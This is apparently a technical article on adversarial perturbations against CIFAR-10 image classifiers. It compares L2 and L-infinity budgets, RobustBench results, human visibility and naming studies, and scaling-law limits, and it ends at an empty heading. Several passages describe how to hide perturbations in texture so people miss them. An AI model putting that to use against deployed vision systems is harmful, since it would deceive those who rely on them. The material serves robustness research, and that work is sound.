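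Adversarial training does not give every image the same protection. On the L-infinity-trained network, the L2 results are:

| Smallest L2 norm that gives a wrong label | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| 0 (already wrong) | 20.6% |
| Up to 0.25 | 15.0% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 16.4% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 15.0% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 11.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 10.2% |
| Above 1.25 | 11.2% |

The perturbation sizes are spread almost evenly over a wide range, so the mean of 0.73 is a poor guide to the size needed for any particular image. For about one image in seven, the predicted class still changes at 0.25 or less, which is close to the ordinary network's average.

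The size of the perturbation also depends on the target class. Carlini and Wagner's average L2 norm was 0.17 for the easiest wrong class, 0.33 for a random one and 0.51 for the hardest. The L-infinity averages were 2.3, 3.3 and 4.8 levels. The gap between the easiest and hardest targets is probably a little smaller than it looks, because misclassified images lower the easiest-target average much more than the hardest-target average. An image already misclassified as a deer needs no change to reach that target, but it may still need a large change to be classified as a ship.

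On this network, an attacker could turn a typical picture into any of the other nine classes, even the hardest to reach, with a perturbation of L2 norm 0.51. Spread evenly, a change of that size would alter each value by 2.3 levels.

Hardened networks also take a larger perturbation to produce a particular wrong label than to produce any wrong label. When Pintor and colleagues required a specific wrong class, the median L2 norm rose from 0.61 to 1.03 on the Mądry network, from 0.69 to 1.21 on the Carmon network and from 0.91 to 1.38 on the Rony network. In L-infinity, the Carmon network's median rose from 10 levels to 16.

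### When the two norms rank networks differently

Of the three networks that Pintor and colleagues tested, the Rony network is the most robust in the L2 norm, where fooling it takes the largest perturbation (0.91), but the least robust in the L-infinity norm, where it takes the smallest (0.024). The Carmon network is more robust than the Mądry network in both norms.

This may be because training protects a network mainly against the kinds of change it includes. An L-infinity training budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 levels but rules out a large change to a single pixel. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of 74 levels to all three channels of one pixel, but only 2.3 levels per value if every value changes equally. Doubling the L2 budget to 1 would still allow only 4.6 levels per value.

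The formulas for a flat boundary make the point more precise. They divide the margin by ‖g‖₁ for L-infinity and by ‖g‖₂ for L2. L-infinity training therefore pushes ‖g‖₁ down relative to the margin, and L2 training does the same to ‖g‖₂. Dividing one formula by the other removes the margin:

smallest L2 norm / smallest L-infinity norm = ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂

If k of the slopes have the same size and the rest are zero, this ratio equals √k. A higher ratio therefore means that the network's response is spread over more pixel values.

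| Network | L2 median / L-infinity median | Equivalent number of equal slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry (L-infinity) | 19 | about 360 |
| Carmon (L-infinity) | 17 | about 300 |
| Rony (L2) | 38 | about 1,440 |

On this reading, the L-infinity-trained networks depend on fewer pixel values. An L-infinity attack can change each of these values only slightly, and changing the others has little effect. An L2 attack can concentrate most of its perturbation on the few values that affect the output most. The numbers in the last column are rough because decision boundaries are curved and the two medians may come from different images.

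Pintor and colleagues' L1 results fit the same explanation. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so the smallest L1 perturbation mostly changes the input values with the steepest slopes. The median L1 norm was 3.0 for the Mądry network, 3.4 for the Carmon network and 8.3 for the Rony network.

The reversal does not always happen. Croce and Hein's L-infinity-trained network was more robust than their L2-trained one in both norms, clearly in L-infinity (0.024 against 0.019) and barely in L2 (0.73 against 0.70). The two networks' L2 curves are almost identical, and both networks still classify about 48% of images correctly at an L2 size of 0.5 and 21% at 1. Training against L2 perturbations evidently does not guarantee an advantage in L2. The strength of the training probably matters as well as the norm, and training with a large L-infinity budget may also give considerable protection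 in L2.

Networks that are more resistant to small perturbations can be less resistant to large, visible ones. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust networks, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared an ordinary network with three L-infinity-trained ones on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of the images correctly, and the others classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which they note helps on average across a wider set of corruptions.

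### Where the budgets of 8/255 and 0.5 came from

Most recent papers on CIFAR-10 report robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 0.5. The L-infinity budget dates back at least to 2017, when Mądry and colleagues used it for their CIFAR-10 network. The L2 budget became common soon afterwards. Rony and colleagues reported their network's robust accuracy at 0.5, and Ilyas and colleagues limited the perturbations in their relabelling experiment to the same size.

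RobustBench, which began in 2020, then used both budgets for its CIFAR-10 rankings. Its founders chose the two norms because they were "the most studied settings in the literature". This is a sensible reason for a benchmark, but using these budgets in the rankings also gives later researchers a strong reason to keep them.

Neither budget appears to come from an experiment on what people can see. Carlini and Wagner describe the budget in the fast gradient sign method as small enough "to be undetectable", and they cite earlier work for the idea that Lp norms roughly follow human perception. This general assumption about small budgets does not establish whether a change of 8 levels, or an L2 norm of 0.5, is too small for people to see on a CIFAR-10 image.

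The budgets are useful for ranking networks because they produce clearly different scores. At 1 level, most hardened networks would score close to their clean accuracy, and at 50 levels they would probably all score close to zero. At 8 levels, the Mądry network scored 44%, which left plenty of room for improvement.

The L-infinity budget of 8/255 is more demanding than the L2 budget of 0.5. On Croce and Hein's ordinary network, 8/255 is about five times the average minimal perturbation in the same norm, while 0.5 is only 2.4 times the average. On their L-infinity-trained network, an L2 budget of 0.5 left 48.0% of images correctly classified, close to the 48.9% left by an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Raising the L-infinity budget to 8/255 left only 23.3%. Higher scores in the L2 ranking than in the L-infinity ranking are therefore weak evidence that L2 perturbations are easier to resist.

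### The best networks on RobustBench

RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. Croce and colleagues want the ranking to reflect the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. They generally exclude networks that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation while classifying. These features often obstruct the attack without making the network much more robust.

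Among the networks that RobustBench distributes, the highest L-infinity score is 73.71%, from a 2024 network with 93.68% accuracy on clean images. The highest L2 score is 84.97%, from a 2023 network with 95.54% clean accuracy. An ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy scores 0.00% in both norms.

Of the 10,000 test images, the leading L-infinity network misclassifies 632 without any perturbation and another 1,997 with perturbations of at most 8/255. The leading L2 network misclassifies 446 without any perturbation and another 1,057 with perturbations of norm at most 0.5. On both networks, well over half the images need a larger perturbation, so the median minimal size must be above 8/255 for the first network and above 0.5 for the second, though the scores do not show how far above.

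Much of the progress has come from more training images. The effect is fairly easy to see because several research groups have trained the same large design, WideResNet-70-16, on different data. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Year and training images | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, CIFAR-10 only | 85.29% / 57.14% | 90.90% / 74.50% |
| 2020, with extra photographs | 91.10% / 65.87% | 94.74% / 80.53% |
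| 2021, with generated images | 88.54% / 64.20% | 92.41% / 80.42% |
| 2021, with extra photographs | 92.23% / 66.56% | 95.74% / 82.32% |
| 2023, with images from better generators | 93.25% / 70.69% | 95.54% / 84.97% |

In 2020, extra photographs raised robust accuracy by 8.7 percentage points in L-infinity and 6.0 in L2. By 2023, models trained with generated images had higher robust accuracy than those trained with extra photographs. The images came from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures and can produce as many as researchers have the computing power to use. Training methods also changed between these rows, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone.

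More data also recovered most of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. For L-infinity, clean accuracy rose from 85.29% to 93.25%, close to the ordinary network's 94.78%. The best L2 networks are more accurate on clean images than the ordinary one, but they are also larger and learned from more images, so this does not show that robustness can be gained without losing accuracy.

Larger networks also raise robust accuracy, but they need more computation. In one set of experiments from 2021, all with generated images, L-infinity robust accuracy was 58.50% for a small 18-layer network, 63.38% for a wide 28-layer network and 66.10% for WideResNet-70-16. With the 2023 data, moving from 28 layers to 70 added 3.4 points in L-infinity but only 1.3 in L2.

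The 73.71% network is larger still, with 94 layers, and scored 3.0 points higher than the 2023 WideResNet-70-16. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which introduced the network, predicts that scores will level off at about 90% with further scaling.

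## When a person can see the difference

Only tests with people can settle whether the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budgets allow visible changes. A difference is visible if a person can detect it when comparing the perturbed image with the original under stated viewing conditions. The conditions matter because a person may miss a change on a small screen and notice it on a large one.

### Ways of testing for a visible difference

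In a side-by-side test, the person looks back and forth between the two images. A flicker test alternates them in the same place, so any difference appears as a flash or a jump. Flicker is usually more sensitive, although a blank screen between the images removes much of the advantage. In the hardest test, the person sees only one image and has to say whether it has been altered. If a whole photograph became 10 levels brighter, people would notice at once in a flicker test, but hardly anyone would notice from a single image, because nothing in it shows its original brightness.

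When people answer yes or no to whether an image has been altered, their detection rate is hard to interpret without their false-alarm rate. Someone who calls every image "altered" catches all the perturbed ones but also raises a false alarm on every original. A detection rate of 80% is strong evidence that people can see the difference if they call only 10% of the originals altered, but very weak evidence if they call 75% of them altered.

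Forced-choice tests avoid this problem. In the two-alternative version, the person sees the original and the perturbed image in random order and has to pick the perturbed one, even if they look the same. Guessing is right half the time, so the chance level is 50%. If the person really sees the difference in a share d of the trials and guesses in the rest, then

share correct = d + (1 − d)/2

A score of 75% therefore means that the person saw the difference about half the time. If the person instead has to pick the odd one out of three images, two of them identical, a guess is right one time in three, so the same detection rate gives a score of 67%.

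As a perturbation grows, the score climbs gradually from chance towards 100%. The just-noticeable difference is the size at which the score reaches an agreed level, often 75% in a two-alternative test. People still see many smaller changes some of the time. Showing that a change is invisible takes many trials, since an experimenter needs roughly 600 to have a good chance of telling a true score of 55% from guessing.

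Researchers can control viewing conditions closely in a laboratory. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), 38 people sat 61 cm from a screen in a dimmed room and pressed one of two buttons to identify an object, such as a cat or a dog. An experiment on whether people can see a perturbation could use the same set-up. Online studies reach more people, but researchers lose control over the screen, the distance and the lighting.

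Many claims about visibility are not based on this kind of test. Carlini and Wagner write that none of their L2 or L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 is "visually distinguishable from the baseline image", but their evidence is a set of printed examples. Inspecting examples can show that a change is visible, and they did notice the changes that turned a handwritten 7 into a 6. Inspection is weak evidence that a change is invisible, because there is no count of correct answers, no chance level to compare it with and no fixed viewing size.

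### What makes a change easy or hard to see

Spatial frequency is the fineness of a pattern, measured in cycles per degree of visual angle, where one cycle is one light stripe plus one dark stripe. People are most sensitive to patterns of roughly 2 to 5 cycles per degree. Much finer stripes blur together, and very broad ones look like gentle shading.

The size at which a CIFAR-10 image is displayed strongly affects how visible a perturbation is. On an ordinary desktop monitor 60 cm away, one degree covers about 40 screen pixels. At its original size, the image is less than a centimetre wide, and its finest possible pattern, alternating light and dark columns, has 20 cycles per degree. People need perhaps ten times as much contrast to see this pattern as they need at the frequency they see best. If each pixel becomes an 8-by-8 block, the pattern has 2.5 cycles per degree, which is close to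 that frequency.

Experimenters display the images at different sizes. Sharif and colleagues showed CIFAR-10 images at their original size and enlarged two and four times, while Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, enlarged them to 256 by 256 pixels. The method of enlargement also affects visibility, because copying pixels into blocks keeps a perturbation's full contrast, while smoothing between pixels weakens its finest parts.

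Changing a pixel value by one level changes the light from the screen by a larger percentage in darker areas. On a typical screen, light output is roughly proportional to the pixel value raised to the power 2.2, so one level changes it by 1.7% at a value of 128 and by 1.1% at 200. In good conditions, people can detect a broad pattern with a contrast of 1% or less, which is why smooth skies sometimes show faint bands where the value changes by a single level. Carlini and Wagner say that flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel is "impossible to detect visually". That is plausible for scattered changes in a detailed photograph, but too strong as a general rule.

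Texture hides changes, an effect vision researchers call masking. A pattern is hard to pick out among others of similar fineness and direction, so grain that changes pixels by a few levels may be visible against a clear sky but disappear in grass. Perturbations should therefore be easier to see in photographs of airplanes and ships against plain sky or water than in photographs of frogs among leaves. In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) expects people to notice small changes more easily in sketches because sketches have no background texture.

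Visibility also depends on the direction of the colour change. Green contributes about 72% of the brightness of white light on a standard screen, red 21% and blue 7%, so people are much less likely to notice a change of 10 levels in blue than in green. Raising red while lowering green changes mainly the hue, and people see fine detail less well in hue than in brightness.

Clustered changes are easier to see than scattered ones if they all go in the same direction. The eye adds up light over small areas, so 16 neighbouring pixels that each brighten slightly can form a visible patch. If half of them darken instead and the two halves alternate like a checkerboard, the changes largely cancel out from a distance.

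### Hiding changes in texture

An attacker can take advantage of masking. In an attack from 2019, a year before they published FAB, Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, limit the change to each pixel according to how much its surroundings vary. For each colour channel, they take the standard deviation of three values: the pixel's own and those of its left and right neighbours. They do the same with the neighbours above and below. If s is the smaller of the two standard deviations and x is the pixel's value, the largest allowed change is

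κ × √s × x

where κ is 0.4 in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

A pixel in a patch of grass may change by about 15 levels if its value is 0.5, its neighbours in one direction have values of 0.4 and 0.6, and the values in the other direction vary more. In a perfectly flat sky, s is zero and the pixel cannot change at all. Nor can a pixel on a clean vertical edge, where the values vary from left to right but not from top to bottom. This restriction is deliberate, because a stray pixel on a straight edge is easy to spot. The attack also raises or lowers a pixel's three channels together to avoid oddly coloured dots.

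The attack works less often than an unrestricted one. With at most 100 of the 1,024 pixels changed, its stronger version cut an ordinary network's accuracy from about 88% to 28%. Another version, which is harder to spot because it usually changes only a few pixels, cut accuracy to 52%. When Croce and Hein let pixels take any colour, changing two was enough to cause a misclassification for at least half the images on a similar task, but the changed pixels stood out. Limiting every change to 0.1, or about 25 levels, still left visible marks on plain backgrounds.

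Croce and Hein judged visibility by inspecting examples, some of them magnified. They showed that an attack can avoid the places where changes are easiest to see and still succeed fairly often, but they did not measure how many people would miss the changes.

### A behavioural test of the norms

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether any Lp norm matches what people notice. If one did, all the just-noticeable changes to a given photograph would have the same size in that norm, whatever their shape. Of the 32 papers they surveyed, 27 used pixel norms in attacks, and none of those 27 gave evidence that the norms matched human perception.

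The researchers used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels, and changed each one in ten ways. Eight altered a chosen set of values by equal amounts, raising dark values and lowering bright ones. The other two followed the perturbations found by gradient-based attacks. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step and stopped when they first noticed a difference. They could step back to see the original again. Of the 68 people who took part online, the researchers kept the 42 who responded correctly to all four control images, in which an obvious change appeared suddenly.

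The table gives some of the median results, with the L2 norms converted to the 0-to-1 scale.

| Photograph and change | Values changed | Just-noticeable change, levels | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda: red in 288 scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 | 3.8 |
| Panda: all channels in 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 | 2.1 |
| Panda: central square, 101 by 101 | 30,603 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Panda: whole image | 268,203 | 9.5 | 19.3 |
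| Cat: red in 288 scattered pixels | 288 | 62 | 4.1 |
| Cat: red in 288 pixels around the eyes | 288 | 37 | 2.5 |
| Cat: central patch, 8 by 12 | 288 | 35 | 2.3 |
| Cat: central square, 101 by 101 | 30,603 | 12 | 8.2 |

For the panda alone, the just-noticeable perturbation varies widely in both norms, from 2.1 to 19.3 in L2 and from 6 to 57.5 levels in L-infinity.

The rows with 288 changed values are also evidence against every other Lp norm as a measure of visibility. If k values each change by a levels, the Lp norm is a × k^(1/p), so for any p, two changes with the same k have equal norms only if a is also the same. But people noticed changes around the cat's eyes at 37 levels and scattered changes only at 62, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p-value < 0.00001).

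In the panda results, people noticed a change to the whole image only at 9.5 levels, but noticed a change to the central square at 6. This is also surprising, because changing more values should make a change noticeable at a smaller size. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's edge, which the whole-image change lacks, stood out against the animal's black-and-white fur.

People were also more sensitive to adversarial noise than to some other changes. In the macaw photograph, they noticed the pattern from a PGD attack at an L2 norm of about 4.1, but noticed the whole-image change, which mostly reduces contrast, only at about 17.3.

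The experiment used only three photographs, and each person decided what counted as noticeable. Cautious participants may have pressed the key a few more times than others, which a forced-choice test would have prevented. But caution does not explain why the same group noticed different changes at such different norms. Of the measures Sen and colleagues compared, the L3 norm varied least, but it still varied considerably.

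### Four ways to spread an L2 norm of 0.5

Suppose the four perturbations compared earlier appear on CIFAR-10 images enlarged eight times, with every pixel copied into a block:

- If every value changes by 2.3 levels, the arrangement decides the outcome. Raising all the values brightens the image slightly, which only a comparison would reveal. Random signs produce a faint grain that texture can hide. Broad stripes across a mid-grey sky would have a contrast of about 4%, which people should see easily.
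- A 4-by-4 grey patch that changes by 18.4 levels covers 32 by 32 screen pixels. In Sen and colleagues' cat photograph, a smaller patch became noticeable at 35 levels and a larger one at 12, so this patch would probably be close to the threshold there. It would stand out on a plain sky.
- One pixel that changes by 73.6 levels in all three channels becomes an 8-by-8 block. This is almost as large as the patch that people noticed at 35 levels, so most people would see it.
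- If one channel of one pixel changes by 127.5 levels, the colour and the enlargement matter most. Many of Sen and colleagues' participants never noticed a single red value change by 128 levels in a large photograph. As an 8-by-8 block, a red or green change would probably be visible, and a blue one would be harder to see.

These are predictions from general facts about vision and from experiments on larger photographs, not measurements on CIFAR-10.

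### Does a small norm mean no visible difference?

A small norm does not guarantee that two images look similar, and images can look similar even when the norm is not small. Sharif and colleagues separate these questions as the sufficiency and necessity of a small norm for similar appearance.

Shifting an image sideways can produce a large L2 norm while barely changing how the image looks. Suppose a vertical edge runs the full height of a CIFAR-10 image, with values of 0.2 on one side and 0.8 on the other. Shifting the image by one pixel changes 32 pixels by 0.6 in each channel. The L2 norm of the change is 0.6 × √96 = 5.9, nearly twelve times the usual budget, although the picture still shows the same edge. If the image instead has vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, the same shift changes every value by 1 and gives the maximum norm of 55.4.

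Sharif and colleagues give two examples from work by Logan Engstrom and colleagues, who used small rotations and shifts to make CIFAR-10 networks misclassify a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. Each change had an L2 norm of at least 15.83 and an L-infinity norm of at least 0.87, and altered at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values. The animals still look the same, but in slightly different positions. By contrast, Borji's 2026 experiments include perturbations with an L2 norm of about 16 that turn CIFAR-10 photographs into coloured noise.

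Rotations and shifts are less convincing examples of invisible changes, because a person who sees the dog next to its rotated copy can probably tell them apart, and in a flicker test the dog would visibly jump. These examples show that two images can look like the same picture even when the norm of their difference is large. Sen and colleagues' results are better evidence that people can fail to notice a large change. About half of their participants had not yet noticed the whole-image change to the macaw when its L2 norm approached 17. The red pixel also went unnoticed, with an L-infinity norm of 0.5.

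A change with a small norm can also be visible if the background is plain. Croce and Hein point out that people easily spot almost any variation in an area of uniform colour, such as sky. A single dark pixel or a set of faint stripes there can have an L2 norm below 0.5. Sharif and colleagues add that the changes in earlier papers' adversarial examples are not necessarily visible. An attack may happen to produce invisible changes even if its norm limit also allows visible ones.

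### How well a norm ranks similar images

A norm could still be useful for ranking changes of a similar kind, even if no single threshold separates visible changes from invisible ones. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) compared people's choices with a ranking by the L1 norm. The study used ten images from CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs. For each image, 20 students and researchers saw the original with up to 20 altered versions that a network misclassified, and picked the five that looked closest to the original.

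On average, a participant's five choices differed from the group's average choice by 0.73 images, while the five versions with the smallest L1 norms differed from it by 1.18. Salamati and colleagues conclude that people agree with one another but not with the L1 ranking.

The difference is modest, however. If everyone had picked five of 20 images at random, the expected figure would have been about 3.75, so the L1 norm agreed with people much better than chance. The test covered only ten images, and their altered versions all came from one search method. It did not compare different kinds of change, such as a rotation and a spot, where Sen and colleagues' results suggest that norms do worst. It also did not show whether the changes were visible, since people can rank images by similarity even when they see a difference in all of them.

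### Are the smallest perturbations visible?

A search found no experiments that measured detection thresholds on CIFAR-10-sized images or showed people minimal-norm perturbations of such images. The available evidence comes from larger photographs.

*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) is the closest test. The researchers attacked 12 ImageNet photographs with six methods at five strengths each, producing 360 images. Under controlled lighting, 18 people saw each attacked image beside its original and rated the difference from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). Average scores between 4.5 and 5 were the most common, mainly because DeepFool often produced changes that people could not detect. Even at the mildest setting, the researchers made DeepFool's perturbations about 25% larger than necessary, so minimal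 ones should have been even harder to see.

This result does not apply directly to CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner measured an average L2 norm of 0.91 for DeepFool on the same ImageNet network, Inception v3. In a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, that is an RMS change of 0.45 levels, and rounding for display may erase much of it. The smallest perturbations found on CIFAR-10 have an RMS change of 0.8 to 1.0 levels for ordinary networks and roughly 3 to 4 for adversarially trained ones. Fezza and colleagues also used no unaltered pairs in their main set, so it is unclear how often people would have reported a difference that was not there.

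Other results suggest that people can sometimes notice changes of about this size. In Sen and colleagues' macaw photograph, the just-noticeable PGD pattern had an RMS change of 2 levels, which corresponds to an L2 norm of 0.44 on a CIFAR-10 image. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people two ImageNet pictures one after the other and asked whether they were the same. The researchers describe an L2 norm of 1 as "barely noticeable". If the pictures had 224 pixels on each side, a common size for such networks, that norm is an RMS change of 0.66 levels.

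The largest study, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), used L-infinity budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people, recruited online, 50 photographs of birds each, one at a time, and asked whether each photograph was perturbed. The 50 were ten photographs in five versions: the original and a perturbed copy at each budget. Participants had first seen examples of a strong and a weak perturbation.

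The same paper reports the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks under attack at these budgets, which allows a rough comparison. Both networks in the table are 18-layer ResNets. On clean images, the ordinary one is 91.7% accurate and the adversarially trained one is 74.4% accurate.

| Budget, levels | People viewing bird photographs | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost always missed the change | 39.2% | 68.3% |
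| 2 | Detected it poorly | 6.5% | 62.1% |
| 4 | Detected it more often than not | 0.04% | 49.6% |
| 8 | Detected it over 80% of the time | 0.00% | 28.4% |

An attacker can therefore fool an ordinary network on most CIFAR-10 images with changes of a size that people rarely noticed in the bird photographs. Many attacks on the adversarially trained network succeed only at sizes that people usually noticed. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) also notes that visible artefacts appear when an attack must reliably fool robust networks.

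The comparison is rough because the photographs were 224 pixels on each side and may have had smoother backgrounds than typical CIFAR-10 images. Participants also saw several versions of the same bird, which may have helped them. A fixed-budget attack usually changes most values by the maximum allowed, so its perturbation has a larger L2 norm than a minimal one.

These experiments suggest that the smallest perturbations for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are hard to see in most photographs, while those for adversarially trained networks are often visible in a direct comparison. A proper test would use forced choice, enlarge the images by a fixed amount and include only perturbations that still cause misclassification after rounding. It would also report results separately for plain and textured images, since an average could hide a large difference between them.

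Researchers disagree about whether visibility should limit the budget. Redgrave and Czajka argue that people may notice changes of 8 levels too easily for the attack to count as a real success, especially where a human operator checks the images. In his 2022 essay, Borji responds to this kind of argument by saying that nobody checks each image in a system that processes millions. Goodfellow says it is a common misconception that perturbations are kept small to make them imperceptible. In his view, researchers limit the norm so that they still know the correct label without asking anyone, and the budget should be as large as possible without changing the object in the image.

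## When people no longer name the original object

A person can notice grain all over a picture of a horse and still call it a horse. In Redgrave and Czajka's survey, people spotted perturbations of 8 levels over 80% of the time, but they were not asked what the pictures showed. After a label-changing perturbation, people no longer name the original object. The original label no longer fits the image, so the classifier's new label may not be a mistake.

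To test whether people still name the original object, experimenters show them one image at a time and ask them to choose a class. Anyone who sees the perturbed version should not have seen the original, since they might remember it. The experiment also needs a baseline from clean images, because people misname some CIFAR-10 photographs even without an attack.

### Equal norms, unequal effects

Sharif and colleagues ran two naming studies on CIFAR-10 in 2018, one for each norm. For each study, they picked 100 random test images, attacked the network published by Mądry and colleagues, and recruited 99 people online. One group saw the clean images. A second saw images from ordinary attacks, which fooled the network but were meant to look like the originals. The third saw images from attacks of the same norm that were meant to mislead people as well. Each person labelled 25 images, choosing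 from the ten classes, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

The researchers controlled how an attacked image looked using SSIM, a score of how similar two images are in structure. In the L2 study, the attack started from an image with a high or low score and reset the perturbation's norm to 6 after every gradient step. In the L-infinity study, the attack alternated gradient steps with small adjustments that raised or lowered the score. The perturbation limit in that study was 0.1, or 25.5 levels.

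| Study | Images | People | Named correctly | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of 6 | Clean | 25 | 93% | 4.31 |
| L2 norm of 6 | Ordinary attack | 38 | 89% | 4.37 |
| L2 norm of 6 | Built to mislead people | 36 | 57% | 2.97 |
| L-infinity norm of 0.1 | Clean | 36 | 91% | 4.45 |
| L-infinity norm of 0.1 | Ordinary attack | 31 | 79% | 3.98 |
| L-infinity norm of 0.1 | Built to mislead people | 32 | 36% | 3.04 |

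The drop from 93% to 89% could easily be due to chance, but the other drops from the clean images are statistically significant. The most important comparison is between the two kinds of attack. Both perturbations had an L2 norm of exactly 6, yet people named 89% of the images correctly under one attack and 57% under the other. A perturbation of this L2 size can therefore have almost no effect on naming or a large one.

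The low confidence in the third group suggests that many people could not tell what the image showed, rather than clearly seeing a different object. Sharif and colleagues got a different result with handwritten digits. A team member edited the images by hand, turning one digit into another by changing about 4.5% of the pixels on average. People then named only 3% correctly, with an average confidence of 4.19.

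The CIFAR-10 naming studies used perturbations with an L2 norm of 6, twelve times the customary 0.5, and an L-infinity norm of 0.1, about three times the customary 8/255. These were 29 times (L2) and 17 times (L-infinity) as large as Croce and Hein's average smallest perturbations for an ordinary network, and about 8 and 4 times as large as their averages for an L-infinity-trained network.

Sharif and colleagues chose the L2 norm of 6 themselves because they found no published upper limit for invisible changes. They accept that smaller budgets may make it impossible to mislead people, but add that such budgets might also stop attacks from fooling the network. The second point is weak for L2, because Pintor and colleagues later found that perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 0.61 could fool the Mądry network on half of all test images. The studies show that a perturbation's norm does not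 determine what people will name, but they do not establish whether people misname images at the usual budgets.

### Naming at a budget of 8/255

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Brian Bartoldson, James Diffenderfer and colleagues tested whether people could still name the objects in images attacked at the usual L-infinity budget. They ran AutoAttack on their own network, which has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and kept the 2,629 test images it got wrong. Three members of the research team labelled each attacked image, marked their confidence as low or high, and then labelled the clean version. GPT-4 labelled the attacked images as a fourth rater.

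On average, the three people named about 64% of the attacked images correctly, 25% lower than for the clean versions. GPT-4 got 44% right. Because some correct answers were probably lucky guesses, the researchers counted an image as still fitting its label only if two of the four raters named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. They counted the other 727 images as invalid.

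For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images "deceptive" and the rest "ambiguous". The perturbations had added features of birds, deer or dogs to the deceptive images. About 280 images, or 3% of the test set, were deceptive, and they are the best evidence that a perturbation of at most 8 levels can put a different object into a CIFAR-10 picture.

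The estimate of human accuracy needs an extra assumption. The people never saw the 7,371 attacked images that the network classified correctly, so the researchers assumed that people would name all of them correctly too. Adding the 1,675 images that the average person got right among the other 2,629 gives

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

This estimate of people's accuracy is on the high side. In Sharif and colleagues' L2 study, people named 93% of clean images correctly, although the network had classified all of them correctly. If the same rate applied to the 7,371 images, the estimate would fall to about 85%. But the raters on the research team knew the dataset well and probably did better than strangers recruited online.

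On these figures, the attack accounts for about 6 of the missing 9.5 percentage points, and photographs that were already hard to name account for the rest. People misnamed about 950 of the 2,629 images in their attacked versions. They also misnamed roughly 300 to 400 of the clean versions, depending on whether "25% lower" means percentage points or a proportion.

The count of 727 invalid images has the same weakness, because an image can count as invalid even if the raters could not name its clean version. AutoAttack also normally skips images that the network already misclassifies, so as many as 632 of the 2,629 images may have had no perturbation.

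AutoAttack uses a fixed limit on perturbation size, so a smaller perturbation might have fooled the network on many of the invalid images while leaving the original object easy to name. But nobody searched for perturbations within 8 levels that would mislead people, so they may exist for many more images than the study found.

Limited evidence for deceptive images came later, from Fort (2025). *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes attacks within 8/255 on a classifier for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Fort showed two of the resulting images to a lecture audience, along with a short list of classes. Most people called a house a "road" and the sea a "mountain", as the model did. With only two hand-picked images and a short list of answers, this is only an illustration of the effect.

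Fort also describes a mistake that is easy to make, found in an earlier attack on the same type of model. The attack started each of its 20 rounds from the last perturbed image instead of the original. The budget of 8 levels applied to each round separately, so the total change could reach 160 levels. Anyone who claims that a small perturbation misleads people should measure the norm of the difference between the original and final images.

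By late 2026, no larger study appears to have repeated either the 2018 naming studies or the 2024 one on CIFAR-10.

### The predicted limit near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted how far robust accuracy could rise if researchers kept enlarging networks and training sets. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million adjustable weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the results. Such a formula is called a scaling law. For generated images as good as real ones, their main version is

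loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the loss measures error on clean and attacked test images together. A straight line then converts the loss into accuracy under attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

With 316 million weights and 100 million images, the first two terms are 0.06 and 0.14, the loss is 0.68, and the accuracy is 74%. Doubling both numbers takes four times as much computation and adds only about 2 percentage points to the accuracy. However large N and D become, the loss can't fall below 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of 89.8%. The researchers estimate that matching their figure for human accuracy would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

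One proposed explanation for the limit is that some attacked images no longer fit their labels, and the estimate of 90.46% accuracy for people seems to support this. But the agreement between the limit and that estimate may be partly luck. A different formula fitted to the same kind of data put the lowest possible loss at 0.52 instead of 0.48, and the straight line relating loss to accuracy converts 0.52 to 87%. The line also can't hold everywhere, since it gives an accuracy of 126% when the loss is zero. The training runs covered only one family of networks and one method of adversarial training, and a better method could have a different limit.

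### Why attacks on adversarially trained networks mislead people more

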